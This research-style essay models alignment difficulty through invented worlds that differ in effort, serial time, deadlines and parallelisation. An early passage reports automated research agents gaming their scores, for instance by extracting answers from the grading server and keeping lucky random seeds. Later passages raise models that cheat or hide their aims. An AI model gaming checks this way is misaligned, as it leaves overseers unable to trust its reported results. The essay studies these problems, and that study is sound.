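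The comparison with the two people is somewhat uneven, because they tuned known methods, while the agents could start from those methods and submit unlimited attempts. If the two people worked eight-hour days, the agents also put in about seven times as many hours. But the agents finished sooner and nearly closed a gap that the people had hardly narrowed. At $22 an hour, 100,000 agents running non-stop for a year would cost about $19 billion. The actual cost of level 6 work could be much higher, because the April experiments used very small models.

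How the agents divided the work matters more here than whether they beat two people. When Wen and colleagues started nine agents without separate directions, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own answers. They made much less progress than agents given separate directions, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two people. Giving each of the nine agents a vague hint was enough to prevent the crowding. A catalogue of 10 million patterns is already divided into separate tasks, but a hundred thousand agents doing open-ended research would need some other way to avoid crowding into the same approaches.

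The agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one found that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, bypassing the teacher. On coding questions, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some extracted the correct answers from the server by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Capping submissions worked only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours.

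Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that cheated, so those entries don't explain the 0.97. Anthropic concludes that people must inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results, which is feasible with only nine agents.

The agents' best method also worked on new kinds of data. It recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still double what the human-tuned methods recovered. The runner-up recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was only half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic says the trial used the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify the method as one that had recovered 0.78. They suspect they set up the trial badly, because they elicited the model's preferences only by making it choose between A and B. They also found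 that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they worked with.

If work on small models often fails to carry over, the researchers in the divisible-work world will have to redo some of it. If they had to redo half, P would rise to 150,000, the median would rise to 2.5 years and the chance would fall to 75%. Even if they had to do all the divisible work twice, the chance would still be 66%.

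Later results on transfer are better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the best methods from AI agents kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* describes a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on this early version for about 60 hours and tried more than 50 solutions. The solution it selected closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in an automated audit. The version Anthropic released after its full process closed 72%. A check of 1,601 runs from the study found cheating in 39.

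All these scores measure what a model does. In a level-6 world, a model with bad aims could do well on every one of them, so the researchers would also need to score how accurately the agents read its internals. They could train hidden aims into small models and count how many the agents find. But planted aims may be easier to find than aims that arise by accident, so agents that learn to find planted ones might still miss the others.

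### Ten thousand agents on one proof

OpenAI has since put a far larger team of agents on a single problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for roughly 90 years mathematicians did not know whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, for a fluid under a smooth outside force. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them worked throughout, they did about 880,000 hours of work, or roughly 100 agent-years. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

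This took a large effort but very little time, as in the divisible-work world, though the catalogue of patterns there would take more than 200 times as many hours. OpenAI's researchers gave some groups the task of proving that fluids always stay smooth and others the task of proving the opposite. They also set easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved that problem in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best insights from each group and pass them to the others.

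So even in this work some steps came after others, and people did some of the dividing and combining. People had also done much of the serial work before the 88 hours began. Scientific American credits the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with first developing the approach, which relies on an outside force. An estimate of L that started on the agents' first day would leave out the time it took to develop that approach.

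The result also doesn't show how much the size of the group mattered. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training teams of agents, points out that nobody tried a single agent on the problem. A thousand agents might have taken ten times as long as 10,000, or hardly any longer.

Mathematics also has a great advantage over most alignment research, because a computer can check a proof. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, and the check took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine reports that the check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Lean would have rejected any false step an agent wrote. Researchers have no comparable way to check the claim that a model has no hidden aims.

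### How many researchers can work at once

The 84% figure assumes that all 100,000 researchers are useful at the same time. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, disputes this kind of assumption in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell contrasts making goods with making discoveries. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can make twice as many goods, but if two research teams do the same work, the second only repeats the first team's discovery. Extra researchers speed up progress only if someone can split the research into different useful tasks and combine the results.

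Trammell's example is speeding up production at a robot factory. No number of engineers will double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, then repeat the process. An accurate simulator of the production line would let more engineers test ideas in parallel. He calls such tools "parallelization technology" and includes software that coordinates teams of AI agents. At any moment, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together.

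In the model used here, that puts a ceiling, c, on the number of researchers who can work usefully at once. If n is larger than c, the median time needed becomes

m = L + P/c

and the remaining researchers have nothing useful to do. The ceiling makes a great difference in the divisible-work world:

| Researchers who can work usefully at once | Median time needed | Chance by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
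| 100,000 | 2 years | 84% |
| 50,000 | 3 years | 66% |
| 33,000 | about 4 years | 50% |
| 20,000 | 6 years | 28% |
| 10,000 | 11 years | 7% |

The required effort and the sufficient technique are the same in every row. With a ceiling of 10,000, this world has a worse chance than the short-deadline world, and hiring another million researchers would not help.

Economists usually assume instead that each additional researcher adds less than the last but always adds something. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, uses an exponent of 3/4, so ten times as many researchers make progress about 5.6 times as fast. Suppose that 10,000 researchers can work without any loss and that this rule applies beyond that number. Then 100,000 do the work of about 56,000, the median is 2.8 years and the chance is 70%. The results therefore depend heavily on whether research has a ceiling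 or only diminishing returns.

Trammell gives two reasons to expect limits in AI research. Experiments take time because some computations need the results of others, and only advances such as faster chips can shorten that time. This time is part of L in the formula. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating plans, learn from one another and combine what they find, which keeps c finite.

Trammell thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment records, so replacing people with AI could raise the ceiling a great deal at once. But identical copies have the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The April experiment had this problem with only nine agents.

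The ceiling could rise during the four years, since researchers can work on raising it. Trammell asks whether AI that improves AI will set off an explosive acceleration, and he distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology keeps pace with the number of researchers, the explosion happens as standard models predict. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, the explosion happens later. If it is slower still, progress may speed up without accelerating indefinitely. Since a slower explosion would delay the dangerous systems, a low ceiling might extend the deadline as well as the work. With a ceiling of 10,000, though, the deadline would have to move from four years to 11 for even odds, and to 22 for the original 84%. Alignment research could also have a lower ceiling than the research that makes AI more capable, in which case the deadline would be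 extended by less than the work.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar test on a very small scale. Four agents in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks, and on one programming problem their average best score was 21% higher. On the fourth task, research on training a small language model, the three extra agents brought no gain. Letting agents communicate did not stop their progress from levelling off. Clearing their accumulated session history from time to time did help, and on another task a team that did this finished 15% ahead of the parallel agents. Clearing the history is a simple form of parallelization technology, so a plateau in one experiment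 may only show that the agents were badly organised.

Experiments with bigger teams show similar results. *Avalon-M1* describes tests in which teams of one to 100 agents worked on 24-hour tasks. The tests come from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's published account of that model. Larger teams scored higher, with diminishing returns. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), adding agents at first made each one more efficient, but then coordination overhead outweighed the gains. Limiting which agents could communicate with each other reduced that overhead.

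It is tempting to fit a curve to such results and extend it. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, offers one:

score = 100 × g/(g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

Here N is the number of agents, t is the time they have, and α, β and γ are constants. Because of the logarithm, adding agents to a large team helps little. If β is near 1, going from 10,000 agents to 100,000 raises g by only about a quarter. But under this formula, enough agents could reach a nearly perfect score however little time they had. *AIRA_2* assumed this property in choosing the formula, so a good fit would not be evidence against Trammell's ceiling.

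The divisible-work world has 100,000 agents, a thousand times as many as the largest fixed team in these comparisons, which has 100. The Navier–Stokes group falls within that range, but it is a single case with no smaller group to compare it with. A ceiling of 10,000 agents is therefore a guess, and so is the assumption that there is no ceiling. The catalogue of patterns is about as favourable a case for dividing work as one could design, since each task is small and separate. Research in which every finding changes what the others should look for would reach its ceiling with far fewer agents.

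### Deciding what to measure and checking the results

Some of the work may also be harder to divide among researchers than it looks. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates empirical research, which involves designing and running experiments, from conceptual research, which involves working out what to aim for and how to measure it. (The third type is direct work on making a particular system more aligned.) He expects empirical research to be the easiest to automate because it needs much the same abilities as AI capabilities research. Conceptual research has no comparably reliable sign of progress to train AI on. He counts the design of tests and measures as conceptual, even though people who run experiments currently do much of it.

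The April experiment fits this division well. Wen and colleagues chose the problem, the score and the data, and the agents did nearly everything else. Anthropic calls the task "unusually well-suited to automation" and thinks the bottleneck may shift from thinking up ideas to evaluating research.

David Demitri Africa makes a similar forecast, with dates, in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026). In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within six to 12 months. Africa expected much less change in turning vague worries into precise questions, such as defining deception precisely enough to write a test and be confident that it measures the right thing. AI might make people about twice as fast at this work, but Africa expected no larger change within 18 months. Africa admits that the quantitative evidence on this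 is thin, and adds that better ways of checking claims about alignment could quickly overturn the forecast.

In the divisible-work world, researchers have to settle what counts as deceptive reasoning inside a model before they can build a detector for it. If that took two more years of serial work, L would be three years, the median would be four years and the chance would fall from 84% to 50%. Those two extra years of thought by a few people would reduce the chance more than doubling the 100,000 person-years would.

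People may also be unable to check the results fast enough. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of agents to work on optimisation theory and several physical sciences with no scientific ideas from people. Within weeks the agents produced research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers estimate would take them months to review. They had checked only part of this work, and found no major scientific error in that part.

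Suppose that people in the invented world must review all the research, that 600 reviewers are available and that they start as soon as results arrive. If each 100 hours of research takes one hour to review, the reviewers need 1.7 years for the divisible part, the median rises to 2.7 years and the chance is 72%. If each 10 hours of research takes an hour to review, they need nearly 17 years, the 100,000 AI researchers would spend most of that time waiting, and the chance is about 2%.

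AI systems could do much of the reviewing, and at this scale they would probably have to. But if copies of one model share biases, as Trammell points out, a copy may approve an error it would have made itself. Reviewers with hidden aims would be worse, and the AI reviewers in this world could have them. This world needs level 6 methods because capable models may hide their aims, and the AI researchers are fairly capable models.

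Jan Leike, quoted by Transformer, thinks it is much easier to build trustworthy AI researchers about as good as human ones than to align systems smarter than people. The divisible-work world assumes that he is right and that weaker methods are enough to align the AI researchers, even if they aren't enough for the systems those researchers study. If the methods aren't enough for the AI researchers either, developers can't safely hand over the work, and 600 people are left with 100,000 person-years of it.

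## A few ideas that take decades to find

The slow-insight world needs hardly any labour, but that labour comes in long chains. Systems there go through a sharp left turn, the sudden jump in ability that defeats earlier alignment methods, so developers need a level 8 theory of how models generalise from their training. The theory has four parts. Each takes one researcher 24 years of consecutive work, and four researchers can pursue the parts side by side. The dangerous systems are six years away. These numbers are as hypothetical as those of the other two worlds. They give

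required effort = 4 × 24 = 96 person-years

m = 24 + 0 = 24 years

chance by the deadline = Φ(log₂(6/24)) = Φ(−2) = 2%

This world takes the least effort of the three main worlds. The whole theory would cost only $96 million, even at a million dollars per researcher per year. But it is the hardest world when measured by technique or by the chance of success, and hiring more people to work on the four parts does not help. Suppose a researcher spends three years defining what it means for a model to have an aim, then finds that the definition fails for models that revise their own aims. The way it fails suggests a better definition, but a thousand colleagues could not have started from that definition three years earlier because nobody had thought of it yet.

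If anything, 2% is too high, because the formula applies the luck of research once, to the whole project. If each of the four parts had its own independent luck, with a median of 24 years, the chance of all four being ready within 24 years would be one in 16. The median for the complete theory would be 48 years, and the chance of completing it within six years would be less than one in a million.

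This world also assumes that no work remains once the theory exists, which affects the effort more than the time. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* describes later techniques as building on earlier ones, so a real level 8 problem would probably also require a good deal of oversight and interpretability work. If 1,000 engineers had to spend a year turning the theory into a training method, the median would rise to 25 years and the chance would still be 2%. But the required effort would rise to about 1,100 person-years, making the short-deadline world the easiest by that measure. The low effort is an assumption, though not an absurd one, because Martin orders techniques by which problems they solve and says he doesn't know how technically difficult each will turn out to be.

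### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares devised the model behind this world to answer a common argument that research that makes AI more capable is justified because it advances alignment even more. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), he supposes that aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can) takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thinks 1,800 people over ten years would be more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years form four chains of 25 years each.

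Suppose AGI is 26 years away. Four people who start on the chains today will finish with a year to spare. If other researchers bring AGI forward by two years, all four chains will be a year short of completion when it arrives. Soares calls this a death sentence, even if those researchers complete all 900 person-years of divisible work in exchange. Without the speedup, 180 people could have started the divisible work in year 21 and still finished in time.

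Losing two years is fatal here because every chain in the toy model takes exactly 25 years, with no luck involved. If 25 years is instead the median, as in the formula used for the other worlds, the loss only lowers the chance of success from 52% to 48%. That is still a bad trade, because the researchers gained nothing they needed.

Soares considers 25 years optimistic. He thinks work such as Einstein's general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, requires someone to withdraw for a handful of years and rebuild the basic concepts. He also thinks technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation learns enough of the machinery to understand the problem while still young enough to find a new approach, and replaces them. If alignment needs three such rounds, Soares doubts people can fit them into the last five years before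 AGI, however large and important the field has become by then.

Soares's examples suggest shorter chains than his model contains. Einstein worked on general relativity for about eight years, from 1907 to 1915. With eight-year chains and a six-year deadline, the chance would be 34%. Soares gets from eight years to 25 or more by assuming that new generations of researchers have to replace old ones, which is partly a fact about human careers. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new model has no reputation to defend. But it is trained on the existing literature, so it may pick up the wrong concepts.

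### Simple to use, hard to find

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, for MIRI, the research nonprofit he co-founded. In it he imagines that people receive a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. He thinks they could then probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

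His example of such an idea comes from the history of neural networks. A network passes numbers through many layers, and each layer reshapes them with an activation function. For decades most networks used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. The ReLU, which later replaced it in many networks, is much simpler:

sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)

During training, a correction signal travels backwards through the network, and each layer multiplies it by the slope of the activation function. The slope of the logistic sigmoid is never more than 1/4. After ten layers, the activation functions alone have reduced the signal to less than a millionth of its strength, so the first layers hardly learn. The slope of the ReLU is 1 for every positive input, so it doesn't weaken the signal there. A programmer can write the ReLU in one line, but researchers took decades to discover, validate and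 popularise it.

If researchers in the slow-insight world received the textbook and the remaining work took a median of six months, their chance of meeting the six-year deadline would be above 99.9%. How sophisticated a method alignment needs in this world therefore depends on whether the question is about finding the theory or applying it. Finding it takes level 8 research, but applying it might be no harder than training a model on written principles, the level 3 method. Martin's scale doesn't separate the two. Its lower levels describe things developers do to a model, such as rewarding the answers people prefer, while levels 7 and 8 describe kinds of research. Martin hopes that insights from level 8 will inspire new alignment techniques but doesn't specify them.

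The difference matters once someone has the solution. If a method is hard to apply, a careless or poorly staffed company may get it wrong even with full instructions. If it was only hard to find, one good paper could be enough for every company willing to use it.

The ReLU is weaker evidence that some ideas require long chains of thought. The function max(x, 0) depends little on a series of earlier discoveries, and a few dozen people trying out simple functions might have found it much sooner. An idea can also arrive late because nobody looked for it, or because computers were too slow to show its advantage. The age of a famous open problem is a poor estimate of L for similar reasons. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Claude helped solve a mathematics problem that had stumped the best mathematicians for 87 years, but the solution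 didn't necessarily require 87 years of consecutive thought.

### How serial is alignment research?

The argument that safety work has to be done in sequence is older than Soares's model. Yudkowsky worried that faster growth would favour unsafe AI in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013). ("FAI" is friendly AI, an older name for aligned AI.) *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a response to him, restates the reasoning that safety research probably depends more than other AI research on insights that build on one another, so it gains less when many people work at once.

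Paul Christiano, who later co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, disagreed in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He listed five claims that the worry about growth relies on. One was that, compared with work on unfriendly AI, the main difficulty in developing a theory of stable goals is its serial depth. He didn't see how anyone could defend a probability above one half for any of the claims, and he put the probability that all five were true below 1%.

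Yudkowsky answered that people can make almost any event, even the Moon landing, look improbable by breaking the path to it into enough steps. He thought some steps in such lists were unnecessary and others were about 90% likely. Christiano replied that a very specific story about the future really is improbable. Most of this dispute concerns economic growth and doesn't affect the slow-insight world, which depends only on the claim about serial depth. A probability of up to one half leaves serious doubt about that claim, but it is far too high to ignore. Both men were relying on judgement, and neither had measured how well safety research can be divided.

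Christiano's later statements do not settle whether he thinks alignment research divides well. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), a podcast interview, he said that faster AI progress is roughly neutral for alignment because it mainly makes everything happen sooner. That would be a strange view if he thought alignment depended on decades of consecutive work, but he did not discuss the point. By November 2026 he thought developers should probably slow down. According to 80,000 Hours, his reasons are that models increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that people need time to build up security, governance and risk management. He could believe all of this and still think the research divides well.

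Several readers of Soares's note accept his arithmetic but question whether alignment needs a theory. One finds the argument convincing only if alignment requires a comprehensive theory. A practical craft might be enough to align AI about as capable as people, and that AI could then help people extend the craft to more capable systems before anyone builds them. The commenter calls this "alignment escape velocity". It works as long as the craft stays ahead of the systems, which would probably require some agreement among developers not to build what they can't yet align. It fails by assumption in the slow-insight world, where the craft stops working at the sharp left turn.

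Another commenter notes that Soares takes his examples from mathematics and theory, and that engineering work is much easier to divide among people, as the rapid technical progress of wartime suggests. The reply is that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve even in principle. On this view, someone must first invent a framework, which is serial work, and only then can an enormous number of engineers help to apply and improve it.

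Much therefore depends on whether researchers already have the framework. They have it for known failures that they can measure, and teams of AI agents have made quick progress on these. Nobody has an equivalent for predicting how a model will behave after it gains abilities that no earlier model had. Someone who expects today's methods to carry over to such models will see alignment as mostly divisible, while someone who expects a sharp left turn will see it as mostly serial.

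### Many attempts at once

Soares also claims that alignment researchers do not "stack". Newcomers with an original vision of how to solve alignment tend to start a new path instead of extending an existing one, so ten of them don't get ten times as far along any path. In his admittedly crude model, every vision would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study along its own path, so a hundred visionaries would need as long as one. The slow-insight world is slightly more favorable, since its four researchers produce parts that fit together.

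Researchers may fail to speed each other up partly because there are so few of them. Suppose that only one pair in 500 sees the problem similarly enough, and gets on well enough, to work faster together. Ten researchers make 45 pairs, so they have only a 9% chance of even one good match. A hundred researchers make 4,950 pairs and can expect about ten.

Separate paths could also be an advantage. Some visions may pay off much sooner than others, and only the fastest has to succeed. Suppose that several teams of four each attempt the whole theory, and that each has the original 2% chance of finishing within six years, independently of the others:

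| Teams | Researchers | Chance that at least one team finishes in time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2% |
| 10 | 40 | 21% |
| 30 | 120 | 50% |
| 100 | 400 | 90% |

Thirty teams would use at most 720 person-years before the deadline, which is more than seven times the 96 that the theory requires but still a small project. If the table is right, a few hundred theorists could be enough to save a world that looked nearly hopeless.

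However, the table relies on a team being lucky enough to finish in six years when its median is 24. If every path to the theory takes at least ten years, all the teams will fail, however many there are. Soares's crude model is the extreme case, in which every path takes exactly 30 years. The table also assumes that the teams' luck is independent. If half of the variance in how long they take comes from the depth of the problem, which they all share, 30 teams have a 24% chance of success instead of 50%.

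Someone would also have to identify the correct theory. A hundred teams might produce several rival theories by the deadline, and in a level 8 world people can't safely run the experiment needed to choose between them. If they choose the wrong one, they may release a misaligned system while fully confident that it is aligned.

### Researchers who think faster

Faster thinking shortens the chain of consecutive work. Faster researchers are easy to confuse with more researchers, because both increase the total amount of research. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, distinguishes the two. Forethought asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine that AI had fully automated the work of making AI more capable. In this scenario, 30 digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person,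 so the company has 900 times as much mental labour. In the slow-insight world, the extra speed would reduce 24 years to less than ten months, but the extra copies would add nothing if each part of the theory still had to be one researcher's consecutive work.

Much smaller gains in speed would also transform this world. If AI researchers who are as good at theory as the four people take over at the start, the results are:

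| Speed of thought compared with a person | Median time needed | Chance by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 24 years | 2% |
| Twice as fast | 12 years | 16% |
| 4 times as fast | 6 years | 50% |
| 8 times as fast | 3 years | 84% |
| 16 times as fast | 18 months | 98% |

Working four times as fast raises the chance from 2% to 50%, but putting four times as many researchers on the same four chains leaves it at 2%, even before counting the limits on parallel research that Trammell describes. People could achieve a little of this speedup without AI. If assistants took over a theorist's teaching, paperwork and literature searches, and this cut the time from 24 years to 18, the chance would rise to 6%. A more gifted researcher might also need fewer steps, and so finish sooner even at ordinary speed.

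In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland assess the value of speed by imagining two AI companies with the same total computing power. The first has 4,000 researchers and a year to work, and the second has 800 less talented researchers and a week. Anyone who expects the second company to achieve far less should also expect a company staffed by many AI researchers who work much faster than humans to achieve far more than today's companies do. The argument is about AI capabilities, but it also creates a difficulty for Soares. If alignment needs serial time as much as he thinks, it would benefit greatly from researchers who can fit decades of thought into a year or two.

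The researchers Forethought interviewed identified computing power as a likely bottleneck, because better algorithms often require experiments that need a lot of it, however fast the researchers think. This is a good reason to doubt a 900-fold speed-up in capabilities research. It applies less to the slow-insight world, where experiments on the dangerous systems are impossible and the remaining work is mostly thinking.

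A more serious problem is that the fast researchers may arrive late. Suppose people work on the theory for four years, and AI researchers who think four times as fast take over for the last two. Together they do 4 + 2 × 4 = 12 years of consecutive work in six years, which gives a 16% chance of success. To reach 50%, the AI researchers would have to think ten times as fast as people, or 19 times as fast if they arrived only a year before the deadline. Christiano expects that there could soon be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people and outperform the best of them at almost everything. If he is right, these speeds are plausible, but the same agents might be the dangerous systems.

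The AI researchers also have to be good at all four parts. If they work four times as fast on three parts but can't do the fourth, a person still needs 24 years for it, and the chance remains 2%. Researchers expect automation to be slowest for conceptual work without a reliable measure of progress, so this is a realistic way for the plan to fail. Trust is another problem, because an AI system original enough to found a new theory of generalisation might already be past the sharp left turn. Developers would then need the theory before they could rely on the system that is supposed to produce it.

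Even with trustworthy AI researchers, people would have to understand the result. One reply to Soares's note points out that deductive proof alone can't establish that a system is aligned, however much mathematics the theory contains, so a computer can't check the whole argument the way it checks a theorem. If AI researchers four times as fast as people finish the theory in six years, and people then need two years to study it, the median is eight years and the chance is 34%. If the AI researchers have unlimited speed, only the two years of human study remain of the 24-year chain, and the chance is 94%.

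## Why the rankings disagree and whether they can be combined

Each measure puts the three main worlds in a different order. The numbers in brackets rank them from easiest (1) to hardest (3):

| World | Required effort | Technique threshold | Chance by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-insight | 96 person-years (1) | level 8 (3) | 2% (3) |
| Short-deadline | 400 person-years (2) | level 3 (1) | 16% (2) |
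| Divisible-work | about 100,000 person-years (3) | level 6 (2) | 84% (1) |

The effort and deadline rankings are exact opposites, so a planner who looked only at effort would be most confident about the world with the least chance of success. For any two of the worlds, one measure disagrees with the other two about which is harder. Because these worlds were invented to make the measures disagree, they aren't evidence of how often the measures would conflict in practice, but they are useful for finding out what causes a conflict. It helps to start with the case where no conflict is possible.

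### When all three measures must agree

The three measures cannot contradict one another across a set of worlds that meets two conditions. First, the worlds have the same deadline T, number of researchers n, serial time L and number of people working through the serial steps, and the luck of research has the same spread, as it does in all three main worlds. Second, of any two worlds, the one that needs the higher level of technique also needs more divisible work, P. Under the first condition, only P varies in the formulas for effort and for the chance. More divisible work raises the required effort and the median time needed, and a higher median lowers the chance. A world that is harder by technique is therefore also harder by the other two measures. Worlds at the same level of technique may have different chances, but a tie on one measure does not count as a contradiction.

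For example, a level 3 world might need 200 person-years of work, a level 5 world 800 and a level 7 world 3,200. With 200 researchers, four years and no serial time, their chances of success are 98%, 50% and 2%. A single axis from easy to hard, like Olah's, is enough for worlds of this kind.

The three main worlds differ in deadline, workforce and serial time, and the most sophisticated technique takes the least labour. With so many differences, it is hard to tell which one matters, so the worlds in each pair below differ in only one way.

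### One difference at a time

The simplest reason the rankings disagree is that deadlines differ. Two worlds each need 400 person-years of level 3 work, which 200 researchers can share, so the median time to finish is two years in both. The worlds tie on effort and technique, but the chance of finishing in time is 16% with a one-year deadline and 84% with a four-year deadline. If the four-year world instead needs 500 person-years and a level 4 technique, it is harder on both effort and technique, but its chance is still 75%, compared with 16% in the other world.

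Worlds can also differ in how much of the work people can do in parallel. Two worlds each have 200 people and four years to do 400 person-years of work. In the first, everyone can share all the work, and the chance of success is 84%. In the second, the work forms an eight-year chain that occupies 50 people throughout, leaving the other 150 idle. The chance there is 16%, the same as if the 200 people had 1,600 person-years of work they could share, so each person-year in the chain counts for four person-years of shared work. With 2,000 people it would count for 40, because the extra people would speed up only the shared work. Since the exchange rate changes with the number of people available, no fixed rate can correct a total in person-years for how serial the work is.

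The third pair differs in how much work the required technique takes. Each world has 200 researchers, two years and no serial work. The first needs a level 6 technique that takes 100 person-years, so the median time to finish is six months and the chance of finishing within the two years is 98%. The second needs only a level 4 technique, but it takes 1,000 person-years, so the median is five years and the chance is 9%. Effort and deadline both rank the second world as harder, while technique ranks the first as harder.

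Sammy Martin allows for a case like this in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*. He thinks oversight that uses interpretability (level 6) is more powerful than scalable oversight without it (level 4), but he admits that interpretability research may turn out to be much easier. Level 6 methods build on level 4 methods, but they could still take less work overall if the level 6 world doesn't need level 4 methods to be as good. Deceptive reasoning there might leave such a distinctive trace inside a model that rough oversight is enough once people can see the trace. Judges good enough to remove deception without looking inside the model, as in the level 4 world, could take ten times the labour to build.

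The last pair drops the assumption that everyone knows how much work there is. One world needs 100 person-years with 80% probability and 10,000 otherwise. The other needs exactly 1,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, there is no luck in the research itself, so the researchers succeed if their budget covers the work:

| Budget in person-years | Chance in the uncertain world | Chance in the 1,000 world |
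|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 100 to 999 | 80% | 0% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 80% | 100% |
| 10,000 or more | 100% | 100% |

The uncertain world needs 2,080 person-years on average, about twice as much as the other world. Yet a budget of 500 person-years, such as 100 people working for five years, gives an 80% chance of solving the problem in the uncertain world and no chance in the other. Required effort also becomes ambiguous, since the uncertain world is harder by the mean but ten times easier by the median. Researchers in the uncertain world would also learn from failure, because if 100 person-years do not produce a solution, they know that they need another 9,900 and can stop.

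Computer scientists have the same trouble comparing search programs that rely on chance. In *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, Hoos and Stützle (2013) discuss programs that return only correct solutions but take an unpredictable time to find them. They call the mean running time "basically meaningless" when there is a time limit, and recommend using the probability of finishing within the limit instead. In one of their examples, the mean and the standard deviation are both 100 seconds. Someone who knows only the mean must allow 10,000 seconds to be sure of a 99% chance of a solution. Knowing the standard deviation as well reduces this to 1,100 seconds, and knowing the exact distribution reduces it to 460.

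They also compare two programs on the same problem. One tends to succeed early or not at all, and its chance of success levels off at about 9%. The other starts more slowly but eventually succeeds. The first is ahead until about 120 steps and the second after that, so the cutoff decides which program looks better, much as the budget does in the table. This is good support for measuring alignment difficulty by deadline, although the comparison is limited because alignment researchers may return a wrong answer and these programs never do.

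### Voting among the measures

If each measure captures something about difficulty, they could be combined by majority rule. One world then counts as easier than another if at least two of the three measures rank it as easier. From easiest to hardest, this orders the main worlds as short-deadline, divisible-work and slow-insight, the same order as technique gives. The short-deadline world ranks as easiest even though it has only a 16% chance.

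A change to one number prevents voting from producing any order at all. Suppose the slow-insight world had a deadline of 24 years instead of six. Its chance would be 50%, and it would move up to second place by that measure. The votes are then:

- The short-deadline world is easier than the divisible-work world by effort (400 person-years against 100,000) and by technique (level 3 against level 6).
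- The divisible-work world is easier than the slow-insight world by technique (level 6 against level 8) and by the deadline (84% against 50%).
- The slow-insight world is easier than the short-deadline world by effort (96 person-years against 400) and by the deadline (50% against 16%).

Majority votes among the three measures form a cycle, with each world ranked harder than one of the others and easier than the third. This happens for any slow-insight deadline between 12 and 48 years. Averaging the ranks produces a three-way tie, because each world comes first once, second once and third once.

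The Marquis de Condorcet discovered such circles in 1785, in elections with three voters and three candidates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Kenneth May used them in 1954 to explain why people's choices between pairs of options often go in circles. He suggested that people pick whichever option is better on more criteria. A researcher who compared possible worlds two at a time could do the same without noticing.

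Circles also turn up in rankings of AI models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark that tests language models in 57 subjects and records several metrics for each. In formal logic, they compared three models by accuracy, speed and answer length. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. They found circles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Because they searched through many combinations of metrics, this shows that circles are easy to find, not that most comparisons of three models produce one.

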